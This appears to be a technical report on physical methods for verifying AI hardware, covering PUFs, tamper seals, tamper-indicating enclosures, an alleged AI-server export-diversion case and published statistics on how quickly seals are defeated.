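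At enrolment, before the chip goes to the host, someone the inspector trusts measures the chip's response and records either the response or something derived from it. Later the inspector sends a challenge. In some PUFs, the challenge selects which of many tiny circuits to compare, so each challenge has its own response. The inspector checks the response against the enrolment record and never reuses that challenge, since the host may have recorded the exchange. A memory PUF has in effect only one response, its power-up pattern, so the chip never outputs the pattern and instead derives a secret key from it.

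However, the response is noisy because temperature, supply voltage and age make some cells flip. A cryptographic key with one wrong bit is useless, so the chip needs error correction.

As a toy example, suppose the response at enrolment is 01101 and the secret is a single bit, 1. The enrolment equipment writes the secret five times, as 11111, and compares it with the response position by position, noting 0 where the two agree and 1 where they differ. The result, 10010, is the "helper data", which the chip can store openly. Someone who reads it can narrow the response down to 01101 or 10010 but can't tell which, and so learns nothing about the secret.

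Months later one cell flips, and the response is 01111. The chip compares this with the helper data by the same rule and gets 11101. Four of the five digits are 1, so a majority vote recovers the secret bit.

Real keys need stronger codes than a five-way vote. If each cell had a 10% chance of flipping, the vote would get each bit wrong about 0.9% of the time, and a 128-bit key would come out wrong about two times in three. Once the bits are reliable, the chip uses a mathematical function to turn them into the final key. It can discard the key after use and regenerate it when the next challenge arrives.

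"Unclonable" means that even the original factory can't deliberately make a second chip with the same variations. But an attacker who learns the response or the key some other way can imitate the chip's answers in software. An ordinary PUF also doesn't stop the host from moving the chip, with its identity intact, to a different board or room.

### SecuritySeal

Sandia's SecuritySeal ties a chip's identity to the surface it sits on. Sandia Lab News' *SecuritySeal* recounts that Todd Bauer and Jason Hamlet had the idea in 2009 and developed a prototype slightly larger than a credit card. It contains two physical unclonable functions (PUFs), one in an integrated circuit and the other a network of resistors printed on a thin polymer film. The user glues the film across the container's opening.

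The device measures both PUFs and combines the results into one signature, from which it derives a pair of keys. The public key is stored in a database with the seal's serial number. The device never stores the private key in memory and instead regenerates it from a new measurement each time the key is needed. To check the seal, a reader sends a challenge that the device can answer correctly only with the private key.

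Lifting or sliding the film changes its resistances. The device then derives a different private key and gives the wrong answer. An intruder who takes the seal off intact therefore can't simply put it back, and can't move it to another container either. An ordinary PUF has no such protection. (Some tamper-indicating enclosures build a PUF into the whole cover.)

The seal's error correction has to cancel out the changes that heat causes in the resistors, but not those caused by an intruder slowly lifting one corner. If it corrects too much, a small disturbance will leave the key unchanged, and if it corrects too little, heat alone will look like tampering. The sides of an AI server warm and cool with its workload, so the amount of correction would need to be tested on a running server. Sandia Lab News gives no rates for missed tampering or false alarms. It quotes Blair, then a manager at Sandia,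 as saying that the seal's signature "cannot be counterfeited", but Sandia was then looking for companies to license the seal.

A wrong response doesn't show what caused it, and a failed circuit may give no response at all. Legitimate repairs are also a problem, because someone has to fit and enrol a new seal each time a technician peels back the film to replace a part.

### The dummy servers

A criminal case in New York shows why this matters for AI hardware. In March 2026, prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro Computer: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor and broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they conspired to send servers with restricted Nvidia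 accelerators to China without an export licence. A company in Southeast Asia allegedly posed as the final customer and bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025.

The manufacturer's compliance staff wanted to see the servers in that company's storage. Prosecutors allege that the defendants placed thousands of non-working replicas there, while the real servers were already on their way to China or in use there. Some of the replicas were in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. The same scheme was allegedly used again for a US Department of Commerce inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. To prepare for the inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked the replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and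 packed the replicas in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work.

The Justice Department's release doesn't specify whether someone moved the stickers from the real servers or printed copies. It describes the staging as an attempt to pass the Commerce Department's inspection, but doesn't state that the inspectors were deceived.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026) still attributes the details about the dummies to the indictment, so his plea doesn't by itself establish that he moved the stickers. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty, that Super Micro is not a defendant, and that the company denies its current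 senior leaders knew of the scheme.

On 8 December the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against another person, Shuwei Shao, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring with Liaw and Chang. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Liaw is awaiting trial, Chang is still at large and the authorities describe Shao as a fugitive. The allegations against all three are unproven.

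### What would have exposed the swap

If the allegations are true, an inspector could have exposed these dummies without any identifier, by choosing a box and switching on the server inside. But a more careful smuggler could leave working servers with older, unrestricted chips. The inspector would then need to know exactly which machine was in the box.

An ordinary label is weak evidence of a server's identity, because it is easy to reprint and a hair dryer may be enough to move it. At best, the deception might be discovered when a repair request comes from China for a server whose number belongs to one supposedly in a warehouse elsewhere. Even an untouched label does not work as a seal, since the host can open the chassis, remove the accelerators and close it again without disturbing the label.

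A particle tag would probably have exposed the replicas if the manufacturer had applied it before shipping and the inspector had the reference images. The smugglers would have had to forge the pattern or remove the tag intact. Tolk requires the adhesive to break up when peeled, but a trial on servers should include peeling with heat. The tag would still identify only the part it was stuck to, so a smuggler could leave the genuine tagged chassis in the warehouse and send the boards to China. To prevent this, the tag would have to go on the accelerator board or across the seam of the chassis.

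With a PUF in each accelerator, a non-working replica would give no response, and a working server with different chips would give the wrong one. Inspectors would have to unpack and power up each server they checked, which is slow in a warehouse, though a small random sample would have been enough if nearly all of the servers were dummies. A correct response would confirm that the accelerator was the enrolled one, but not whether the server had been opened or what the accelerator had done since the last visit.

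A key that the manufacturer stores inside the accelerator would work in much the same way. Nvidia's H100, one of the chips named in the indictment, already has a unique private key that the company sets during manufacture. Unlike a PUF's key, this key remains in the chip when the power is off, so an attacker with a good laboratory has more time to try to extract it. An attacker who succeeded could copy the key perfectly into a dummy containing a cheap computer, which could then answer as the real accelerator would.

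All of these identifiers depend on someone checking them. KION reports that the indictment alleges Sun supplied photographs and videos of the staged servers while one of the manufacturer's auditors was elsewhere, being entertained at the customer's expense. Pictures of a particle tag could also have been out of date. A key allows a better remote check, because the auditor can send a new number and an old recording won't contain the answer. But the dummy could forward the number over the internet to the real accelerator in China and send back its answer. Relaying it over 1,500 kilometres adds at least 10 milliseconds to the round trip, but an auditor could detect that delay only by timing the reply and knowing how quickly a genuine accelerator on site would respond.

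## Tamper-indicating enclosures

An intruder can avoid a loop seal by cutting through a cabinet's wall, driving out its hinge pins, or pushing a tool in beside a cable. A tamper-indicating enclosure covers these routes because its whole surface, or the whole space inside it, reacts to an intrusion. Smartt and Gastelum consider enclosures and seals equally important, but report in *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (2015) that researchers had worked less on enclosures.

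Enclosures differ in how they respond to a breach. Some show a visible mark that remains until an inspector sees it. Others contain sensors that record or transmit a signal. The most drastic carry out a tamper response, an automatic action such as erasing a secret key. The choice matters to the host because a false alarm that erases a key can put a working machine out of service, whereas a mark left by accident has to be explained to an inspector.

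None of these enclosures will keep out a determined attacker. *Survey of High Security Tamper-indicating Enclosures* (Black, 1991) reviewed products for treaty verification, assuming an opponent with the resources of a national laboratory. It described them as designed to detect an attack by determined force but not to prevent it.

### Metal boxes and the marks on them

The IAEA often uses anodised aluminium, for example in its surveillance cameras and the bodies of its RMSA seals. Anodising turns the surface of the metal into a layer of aluminium oxide with a different texture and crystal structure. A cut exposes the bare metal, so an intruder has to restore the oxide as well as fill the hole. The agency also has larger, powder-coated equipment cabinets, on which repairs are hard to hide.

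Inspectors check these boxes by sight and touch. Smartt told Rock-Torcivia (2025), in *R&D 100 Winners protecting nuclear materials*, that an inspector can have trouble telling an ordinary scratch from a sign of tampering. This is harder on larger boxes, and the back and underside may be out of reach. Most of a server's surface is hidden until someone slides it out of the rack.

Inspectors can also wrap an object in several layers of plastic film printed with different ink patterns, shrink the film with heat and photograph the result. Blair recommends this for oddly shaped objects because it needs few tools and no surface preparation, but warns that the film is not very durable. The method would suit a server in a shipping crate better than a running server, which needs airflow for cooling.

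Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment and the American Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have worked on unpowered enclosures, with optical fibres embedded in the walls, for use in dismantling nuclear warheads. *A Passive Tamper Indicating Enclosure* (2012) adds a second design, based on acrylic.

#### Finding a repaired hole with eddy currents

If the host owns the container and won't allow a coating, inspectors can measure the metal itself. An eddy-current probe is a coil carrying an alternating current. It induces small circulating currents in nearby metal, and these change the coil's impedance. Drilling, plugging or welding alters the metal's conductivity or magnetic permeability, so the probe gives a different reading at that spot.

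*Eddy-Current Testing of Welded Stainless Steel Storage Containers* describes such a scanner, which Tolk and Stoker developed at Sandia in the late 1990s. A proposed vault at the Savannah River Site would have held 5,000 steel containers of nuclear material and had no utilities, which ruled out cameras. The scanner turned each container on a fixture while probes moved over its surface.

To test the method, the researchers drilled two 1 mm holes and two 2 mm holes in a steel plate and pressed in plugs machined from the same piece of steel. They gold-plated one plug of each size so that current would cross the join more easily, making the repair harder to detect. After they ground the plate smooth, it looked unblemished and the plugs were extremely difficult to feel. The plugs still showed up in the scan, though the gold-plated ones gave a weaker signal.

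The scanner could also identify containers by their welds. Two scans of one weld gave almost the same curve, while a scan of another container's weld gave a clearly different one. That comparison covered only two containers, so it can't show how often two welds among 5,000 would look alike.

A server chassis is harder to scan than a smooth steel can because it has vents, folded edges and rivets, and an inspector would have to take it out of the rack to scan every side. A plain metal box built to hold the server would be easier to scan. Tolk and Stoker suggested the method for electronics enclosures but had not yet tested whether the readings stayed stable over long periods.

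### Materials that bleed and bruise

Sandia has spent years trying to develop materials that make damage obvious at a glance. It calls them "bleeding" or "bruising" materials because they permanently discolour where someone damages them.

The early versions used microscopic capsules of liquid mixed into a plastic. A drill would break the capsules, and the liquid would change colour. Smartt, Corbin and colleagues report in *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures with Visually Obvious Tamper Response* that Sandia began with dyes that fluoresce when released. The three most promising compounds were unstable over several months. A more stable replacement was less sensitive, and the inspector needed an ultraviolet lamp and a yellow filter to see it.

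The next version would need no lamp, because the capsules would hold a dissolved metal salt and the surrounding plastic would contain a molecule that turns a strong colour when it binds to the metal. *Novel Tamper-Indicating Materials* (Corbin, 2021) describes a test of this reaction without capsules. The team put a drop of metal solution on the plastic, waited 25 minutes and rinsed it for five minutes. An iron salt gave the most dramatic colour, which survived the rinse. Hydrochloric acid could reverse the reaction, but it also destroyed the plastic, so an intruder who used it to remove the stain would still leave visible damage.

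The capsules caused more problems than the colours. With the first polymer shells, some colour appeared during manufacture, before anyone had broken a capsule, and the contents degraded in storage. The team switched to silica shells, which are less permeable and less likely to break early. It also had difficulty making one of its sensing molecules, achieving a yield of only about 5%.

*Tamper-Indicating Enclosures with Visually Obvious Tamper Response (Final Project Report)* describes how Sandia then split the work in two. The lab kept the capsules for a coating that inspectors could spray or paint onto a surface, and developed a different, oxygen-sensitive material for custom-moulded enclosures. A coating would be more convenient for AI hardware because it could be applied to a finished chassis or circuit board, but the moulded material is further along in development.

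#### The oxygen-sensitive material

Like the Puck seal, the moulded material darkens when L-DOPA reacts with oxygen. Smartt, Corbin and Livesay made the first samples in a nitrogen-filled glovebox (*Visually Obvious Tamper-Indicating Enclosure based on 02-Sensitivity*, 2020). They injected bubbles of alkaline L-DOPA solution into half-set silicone. When the silicone had cured, they encased it in clear epoxy, which lets very little oxygen through.

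They then drilled through the epoxy in ordinary air and photographed the sample over 22 hours. Brown spread outwards from the hole as oxygen moved through the silicone, until the faint yellow bubbles had turned dark throughout the sample. The team later replaced the bubbles with coloured water beads because they were easier to mix in and gave each piece its own pattern. It has since made complete enclosures, including one with a double cylindrical wall. In 2025 it won an R&D 100 award, an American prize for new technology.

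The evidence an inspector sees depends partly on when they arrive. Sandia National Laboratories' *Tamper Indicating Material for High-Value Assets* (2026) lists quick location of the damage as an advantage, because the colour starts at the hole. But the small sample was dark all over within a day, so an inspector who came a month later would have known that someone had drilled it but not where. Larger panels should show the location for longer, because diffusion time grows roughly with the square of distance. A stain that crosses a small sample in a day might take about three months to cross a panel ten times as wide.

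Temperature limits the material in two ways. The original solution was mostly water, which freezes and boils too readily for some sites. Mixing the water with glycerol or a glycol kept it liquid from about −46 °C to above 100 °C, and the colour change still worked. Heat may also let more oxygen through an undamaged shell, causing a false alarm. Smartt and colleagues planned tests for this, and the Pucks later darkened at 55 °C without any tampering.

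The Puck results are more encouraging for enclosures than for seals, because at room temperature only the Pucks with plugs for a wire aged badly. A closed box for a nuclear sample needs no plugs, but a box around a running server needs openings for power, data and usually coolant, and the airtight joint at each opening would have to last for years in warm air.

In March 2026 Sandia National Laboratories rated the material at level 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which normally means that a prototype has worked in a relevant environment. Sandia was still testing the effects of extreme temperatures and ultraviolet light, and looking for partners to commercialise the material. The ingredients are cheap, and Corbin said people could buy them at a hardware shop or on Amazon. The larger cost for a data centre would be replacing panels after authorised repairs, because the blackening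 is permanent.

### Walls that send a signal

A sensor in an enclosure's wall can record when an intrusion happens, as an active loop seal does, and report it immediately if it has a data link. The IAEA's newer cameras have a fibre mesh in their housings for this purpose, and its EOSS seal has a conductive foil. Such systems need power and cost more than a plain metal box.

Enclosures that rely on sensors also need a secure memory. A light sensor inside a dark box detects an open lid, but its reading returns to normal once the intruder closes the lid. Smartt and Gastelum therefore require either an irreversible change or an authenticated record of the event that nobody can erase.

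Oak Ridge National Laboratory tried to make a sensing wall that could fit around almost anything. Its Whole Container Seal, which Smartt and colleagues described in 2014, is a conductive fabric with small circuits, called nodes, attached at intervals. The nodes measure the electrical resistance between one another, and a computer turns the measurements into a map of the fabric. The inspector would join several pieces of fabric around the container with zips or conductive Velcro.

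In one test, the laboratory put two nodes on a sheet 30 cm square and cut it down the middle. About a second before the cut was complete, the resistance had risen only from 5.29 to 5.42 ohms, or 2.5%, and it jumped when the sheet came apart. A small drill hole would presumably change the resistance much less than a long cut, so the spacing of the nodes matters, and the team was still working it out. It had also built a 60 cm sheet with nine nodes. Two or three such sheets could cover a server, but they would trap its heat.

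### Meshes that erase keys

Banks and cloud companies face a similar problem on a smaller scale with hardware security modules, the small computers that hold their most valuable cryptographic keys. A module uses the keys on request but never reveals them. If somebody breaks into it, the owner wants the keys erased before the intruder can reach them.

The strongest modules sit inside a mesh of fine conducting tracks. A monitoring circuit checks the tracks continuously. A drill that cuts one track or connects two of them changes the electrical signal, and the circuit erases the keys. The loss of a key also leaves evidence, because the module can no longer answer an inspector's challenge. (*New Tamper-Indicating Seals* proposes seals that erase stored information in this way, and calls the information "anti-evidence".)

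FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, has four security levels. At Level 3 and above, a module must detect physical attacks and respond by erasing its secrets (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, *Anti-Tamper Radio*, 2021). Level 4 also requires a complete protective envelope that detects penetration from any direction.

Two certified products show how much the levels can differ. Amazon's key-management module has Level 3 physical security, and its protected boundary is the chassis of the whole appliance, which is hard metal with a removable cover. According to the public documentation, an internal switch triggers the erasure. A switch detects an open cover but not necessarily a hole drilled in the chassis wall. The IBM 4767, a plug-in server card certified at Level 4, has a mesh around its sensitive parts, as well as voltage and temperature sensors.

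The evidence for mesh envelopes is good but incomplete. The security researcher Ross Anderson analysed an earlier IBM card, the 4758, and found that it protected well against physical attack. In 2021 Staat and colleagues knew of no public report of a successful real-world attack on a state-of-the-art module. But manufacturers keep the details of their protection secret, so outsiders have had little chance to test it. Less complete protection failed in two payment terminals, where another team got needles past the tamper detection and could extract card data and PINs.

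A mesh has to work while the module is in a warehouse or on a lorry, so the monitoring circuit needs a battery. If the battery runs out, the module must be treated as possibly tampered with. Making the mesh takes several intricate steps and intensive quality control. Technicians can't open the mesh to replace a part and then reseal it.

Heat is another obstacle to enclosing AI hardware in a mesh. A cryptographic card gives off little heat, while a current accelerator can draw more than 1,000 watts. A mesh around an accelerator would have to let that heat through without leaving a path for a probe.

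A mesh may not need to cover the whole board. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor argue in *SoK* that designers should first make the chips on a board authenticate one another and encrypt the data they exchange, so that a probe on the wires between them would pick up nothing useful. Physical detection would still have to cover simple logic and analogue parts such as power regulators, which can't use cryptography. The chips themselves would also need protection if the attacker were a government.

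### Covers with a built-in PUF

A physical unclonable function (PUF) can remove the need for a battery. Vincent Immler and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 with B-TREPID ("batteryless tamper-resistant envelope with a PUF and integrity detection"). Its cover contains a fine mesh of electrodes. Small manufacturing differences give each mesh its own pattern of capacitance, a measure of how much charge the electrodes hold between them.

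When the power comes on, a circuit under the cover checks the mesh for broken or touching electrodes. It then measures the capacitances, corrects for noise and derives a key that unlocks the protected device's software or data. The key doesn't exist while the power is off. If someone drills through the cover while the device is in storage, the drilling changes some of the capacitances, so the circuit can't derive the right key at the next start.

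The battery-free protection applies only while the device is off. Once the device is running, the key is in memory, so the circuit has to keep checking the cover and erase the key if anything changes. It also has to tolerate the effects of heat and age but still detect a small hole, the same compromise Sandia faced with SecuritySeal.

Immler's group later made covers that protect a module on a circuit board, using ordinary flexible circuit-board technology that many factories can produce. An older, smaller design by Tuyls and colleagues coated a single chip. Staat and colleagues consider PUF covers promising but hard to extend to a complete system. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which Immler co-wrote, lists protection against physical attacks, possibly by states, among the open challenges for AI hardware.

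### Radio waves inside a chassis

Inside a metal server case, a radio signal travels from one antenna to another by many paths, reflecting off the walls, boards and cables. A foreign object changes some of those paths. Staat and colleagues used this effect to monitor the inside of a whole server without wrapping anything around it.

Someone first records a reference measurement when the server is known to be untouched. The system then keeps measuring how strongly each radio frequency gets from one antenna to the other. If *a* is the strength now and *b* the strength in the reference, it calculates a deviation

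*d* = 1 − 2*ab* / (*a*² + *b*²).

The deviation *d* is 0 if the two strengths are equal and approaches 1 as they move apart. For example, if a signal doubles in strength, *d* is 0.2. The system averages *d* over the frequencies it monitors and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. In a finished product, the alarm would make the server delete its confidential data.

The researchers began with an empty aluminium box and a robot that lowered medical needles through holes in its lid. They could detect needles as thin as 0.1 mm once the needles were 16 mm inside. They detected nothing in the first centimetre or so, because the radio field is weak next to a metal wall.

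They then tested a working Dell server about 9 cm high. For ten days the robot repeatedly pushed a 1 mm needle 40 mm into the case, while the processors alternated between idling and full load. The fans and changes in temperature disturbed the signal, so the team first took 300 readings without the needle and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. With the threshold just high enough to avoid every false alarm, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions using a laboratory instrument, and at 90 to 108 using a pair of radio chips costing less than $5 each.

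These figures leave out much of the server. The needle could enter through 170 holes, but the team excluded 53, nearly all in an area that the antennas covered poorly. More antennas might help there. The underside of the main circuit board would probably also be hard to protect, because it lies close to the bottom of the case.

The attack was also fairly simple. It used metal needles and holes that already existed. A real intruder might use a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire, which would disturb the radio waves less, but would also have to drill the holes, and the drilling might set off the alarm. Staat and colleagues recommend that an independent team with full knowledge of the system try to defeat it.

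For a treaty, the main concern may be that somebody replaces a board, a far larger change than inserting a needle. An open lid disturbed the signal more than any of the needles did. Inspectors who were concerned only with large changes could set a higher threshold and get fewer false alarms. They would still need to detect needles if the server held a key that an intruder could use to imitate the server.

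#### Adding a reconfigurable surface

*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues, 2025) addresses three weaknesses of the original system. The original used 7 GHz of radio spectrum, which could cause interference and regulatory problems. Fans could trigger false alarms. An attacker who built a replica of the computer might also work out how an intrusion would change the signal, then transmit a second signal to cancel the change.

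The researchers put a circuit board with 64 small reflectors inside the case. Each reflector has two settings, and changing them alters the paths of the radio waves. The researchers tested the setup on a working desktop computer measuring 43 × 43 × 20.5 cm. A robot inserted a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm deep at 250 positions.

Using the full 7 GHz, the system detected the needle at every position. Using only 20 MHz, about the width of a basic Wi-Fi channel, it missed the needle at 77.2% of positions with the reflectors in one fixed setting. Across 50 random settings, the share missed at the same frequency ranged from 36% to 70%. The team could choose a good setting without knowing anything about the attack, by making the received signal as weak as possible. The waves then nearly cancel one another, so even a small disturbance noticeably changes the signal.

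The fan experiment, run at a slightly different frequency, shows the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. The team first set the threshold with the fan off, then switched the fan on and tried both the old threshold and a new one. To make the system less sensitive to the fan, the team also searched for a reflector setting that kept the signal steady while the fan ran.

| Reflector setting | Condition | False alarms | Needles missed |
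|---|---|---|---|
| Random (average) | Fan off | 0% | 23.8% |
| Random (average) | Fan on, old threshold | 83.4% | 6.9% |
| Random (average) | Fan on, new threshold | 0% | 77.0% |
| Chosen to ignore the fan | Fan off | 0% | 24.8% |
| Chosen to ignore the fan | Fan on, old threshold | 2.4% | 20.0% |
| Chosen to ignore the fan | Fan on, new threshold | 0% | 22.8% |

Choosing the setting helps, but even 2.4% is far too high for a system that erases keys. At one reading per second, a 2.4% chance of a false alarm per reading would produce about 2,000 false alarms a day. The zero false-alarm rates may not hold in later readings, because the team set each threshold at the largest deviation it had seen in the untampered computer, which guarantees no false alarms in that same data. The ten-day server test has the same limitation.

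To resist the cancelling signal, the system keeps the reflector setting secret, so an attacker doesn't know exactly which change to cancel. The researchers simulated an attacker who transmits an average correction instead. At the frequencies where the reflectors had the most effect, this attacker got the needle past the system less than 10% of the time. This protection depends on the setting staying secret, rather than on the computer being impossible to copy.

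### Size, power, heat and repair

Mesh envelopes have been used commercially, but only on cards. PUF covers have protected only chips and modules on circuit boards. Radio sensing has worked in a complete server and a desktop computer, although the measuring instruments were outside the case in both experiments. Amazon's module responds to tampering across a whole chassis, but it apparently relies on a switch on the cover to detect it.

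| Enclosure | Largest object tested or in use | Power in storage and transport | Cooling | False alarms | After an authorised repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anodised or painted metal | Equipment cabinet | None | Vents need separate protection | Ordinary wear can look suspicious | Re-examine the surface |
| Eddy-current inspection | Steel storage container | None | No effect | No published rate | Scan again |
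| Oxygen-sensitive material | Small containers | None | Insulates the contents | Heat and leaks can darken it | Replace if opened to air |
| Conductive fabric | 60 cm sheet | Needed | Blocks airflow | No published rate | Close and recalibrate |
| Mesh envelope | Plug-in card | Battery | Traps heat | No published rate | Replace the module |
| PUF cover | Circuit-board module | None | Covers the parts that heat up | Heat and ageing can alter the key | Fit and enrol a new cover |
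| Radio sensing | Server about 9 cm high | Battery | Works with fans running | Depends on threshold and fans | Take a new reference |

Detection rates from different designs are hard to compare. Harrison and colleagues found that researchers typically test their own systems against attacks they chose themselves, and rarely measure how small a realistic attack could be. Radio detection of a 1 mm needle and eddy-current detection of a 1 mm plug are both useful results, but they don't show how the two methods would perform against the same attack.

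Radio sensing interferes least with cooling, since the fans and vents stay where they are. But the published tests used air-cooled computers. Water absorbs radio waves at these frequencies, so coolant moving through hoses could disturb the readings as the fans did. Staat and colleagues varied the processor temperature by more than 20 °C but didn't test the cold, humidity, vibration and shocks of shipping. If ordinary road shocks made the system erase its key, it would be useless for transport.

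Radio sensing also makes repairs easier, because technicians can close the case and record a new reference. But if the host could record the reference alone, it could install a hidden device during a repair and have the system accept it as normal. Each time technicians opened the case, an inspector would have to confirm, in person or some other way, that the server was in an acceptable state when they recorded the new reference.

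## How quickly seals are defeated

Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team tested other people's seals by trying to defeat them. Johnston, a physicist, led the team at Los Alamos National Laboratory from 1992 and later at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Over about two decades, the team attacked hundreds of kinds of seal. It published statistics but was careful about sharing its methods, and Los Alamos announced early on that the researchers would not freely distribute information on how to defeat the seals.

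In the team's main survey, a practised person could defeat half of 244 kinds of seal in 43 seconds or less. The meaning of this figure depends on what the team counted as a defeat and when it started timing.

### How the team worked

In a vulnerability assessment, assessors look for ways to defeat a security device, demonstrate them and propose countermeasures. Johnston distinguishes this from ordinary testing, such as measuring a seal's strength or resistance to heat. The IAEA's requirement that a seal withstand a 30 kg load, for example, is useful, but testing for it doesn't involve anyone trying to fool an inspector. Johnston also objects to treating an assessment as an exam that a seal can pass, because he thinks every security device has vulnerabilities. In his view, an assessment that finds none is worthless and should be repeated.

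The team's process had 12 steps. Members first found out how people actually used the seal, and made sure to talk to junior staff because managers and manufacturers often had an unrealistic picture. They played with samples, brainstormed attacks, and played with the samples again. Nobody could criticise suggestions at this stage, and Johnston welcomed silly ideas because they sometimes lead to practical ones. The team then ranked the ideas, partly developed the best, worked out which were feasible and devised countermeasures. Sponsors were rarely willing to pay for the last four steps, in which the team perfected the attacks, demonstrated them, and rigorously tested both the attacks and the countermeasures.

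The team defeated every seal it studied, which isn't very surprising because it treated "no attack found" as a failure and kept looking until it found one. Its speed is more informative: for half the seals in the main survey, it took 12 minutes or less to think of an attack that eventually worked.

Johnston counts at least 105 distinct kinds of attack, most of which fall into ten classes. An attacker can open a seal without damaging it, or damage it and hide the damage. They can replace it with a duplicate obtained from the factory or a counterfeit made elsewhere. They can plant a defect before anyone installs the seal, interfere with the sealing itself, or change the records. Attacks on electronic seals and attacks on automated readers are two more classes. In the remaining class, the attacker provokes a mistake by the security staff or waits for one. Several of these attacks do not touch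 the installed seal, so stronger materials would not stop them.

### What counts as a defeat

Whether an attack goes unnoticed depends on how closely the inspector examines the seal. *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston and Garcia, 2002) therefore sorts defeats into four types.

| Type of defeat | Inspection that the attack gets past |
|---|---|
| 1 | The usual or recommended procedure |
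| 2 | An unusually careful look at the outside of the seal |
| 3 | Opening the seal and carefully examining the inside and outside |
| 4 | State-of-the-art forensic analysis |

The team classified an attack as a type 4 defeat when they could identify no method that would detect it. About 15% of the 289 attacks in a survey of 198 seals fell into this category. Nobody can prove that an attack is type 4, because some other technique might reveal it.

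The later survey of 244 seals used a standard closer to type 1. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) counts an attack as a defeat if it reliably fooled the inspection procedure in actual use for that application. If a seal had no particular user, Johnston's team followed the manufacturer's recommended procedure or, if there was none, made up one it considered typical. An attack could therefore count as a defeat even if a closer examination would have exposed it. With the IAEA's metal cap seal, for example, an attacker who fooled the inspector on site would still have to fool the staff in Vienna.

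The evidence that the attacks worked also varies. Johnston gives this breakdown for all 393 attacks in the survey:

| How the team decided that the attack worked | Share of attacks |
|---|---|
| Seal users or inspectors missed it in a rigorous blind or double-blind test | 7% |
| They missed it in a less formal test | 7% |
| They watched a demonstration and agreed that it would work | 22% |
| A briefing convinced them | 30% |
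| The team relied on its own experience, with no user available | 34% |

Someone outside the team examined the attacked seals and failed to spot the tampering in only 14% of the attacks. In another 52%, users agreed with the team after hearing how the attack works. Their agreement is some evidence, since few people like to admit that their own seals don't work, but it is not the same as missing the tampering in an inspection. For the remaining third, the only evidence is the attackers' opinion.

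### What the times measure

The team published several surveys as its collection grew. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia report defeating all 94 seals in an early survey. The survey of 198 seals appeared in 2002, followed by one of 213 in 2005 and one of 244 in 2006. The surveys apparently include many of the same seals, so adding their totals would count those seals more than once.

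Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals* (2006) reprints the results for 213 seals alongside those for 244, which allows a comparison.

| | 213 seals: mean | 213 seals: median | 244 seals: mean | 244 seals: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack time | 2.7 minutes | 1.0 minute | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies | $144 | $5 | $78 | $5 |
| Extra cost of attacking another seal of the same kind | 42 cents | 9 cents | 62 cents | 9 cents |
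| Time to devise the attack | 5 hours | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The mean attack time fell by almost half between the two surveys, and the 31 additional seals can't explain the drop. Even if the team had defeated all of them instantly, the mean would have fallen only to about 2.4 minutes. Either the team found faster attacks on seals it had already studied, or it changed how it counted. The table for 244 seals uses only the fastest attack on each seal, but it is unclear whether the table for 213 does too. The two surveys are therefore not evidence that seals were getting worse.

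The mean defeat time for the 244 seals is about twice the median because a few seals took much longer than the rest. A graph in Johnston's *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006) shows that one person could defeat most of them within about two minutes and all of them within about 30 minutes.

These times are for one person working alone who has practised the attack and uses only simple tools and methods. Johnston's 2006 talk *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* defines attack time as "time actually spent at the container". That excludes time spent devising and rehearsing the attack, and becoming proficient often took much longer than having the idea. It presumably also excludes making tools or counterfeit parts, since Johnston and Garcia want assessors to report off-site preparation separately. Getting into the building isn't included either. The median of 43 seconds is therefore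 a good estimate of how long a guard would have to look away, but it understates the whole effort.

The Vulnerability Assessment Team chose to use simple methods. Its Argonne page, *More Information about the VAT* (2013), describes a focus on quick attacks that almost anyone could carry out. Los Alamos had plenty of advanced equipment, but Johnston had not yet seen a seal that took such equipment to defeat, even among those in nuclear use.

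### Expensive seals and electronic seals

The most expensive seals in the survey cost about 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but price was almost useless as a guide to security. Johnston found a correlation of *r* = 0.10 between price and defeat time, which means price accounted for about 1% of the variation in defeat times. On average, defeat time rose by about 0.3 seconds for each extra dollar.

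The exact slope is not reliable. Johnston fitted a straight line to prices ranging from cents to hundreds of dollars or more, so a few expensive seals probably have a large influence on it. He also counted every attack, so a seal with eight known attacks appears eight times. But the broad finding held when he replaced price with a rating of how high-tech each seal was. The correlation was 0.19, which is still weak.

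Johnston argues that electronic seals perform poorly because they have more parts to attack and because inspectors trust the electronic reader too much. Inspectors tend to believe the reader when it accepts a seal, even if the seal is visibly damaged. In *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* (2006), Johnston claims that an electronic reader often makes inspectors less likely to detect tampering.

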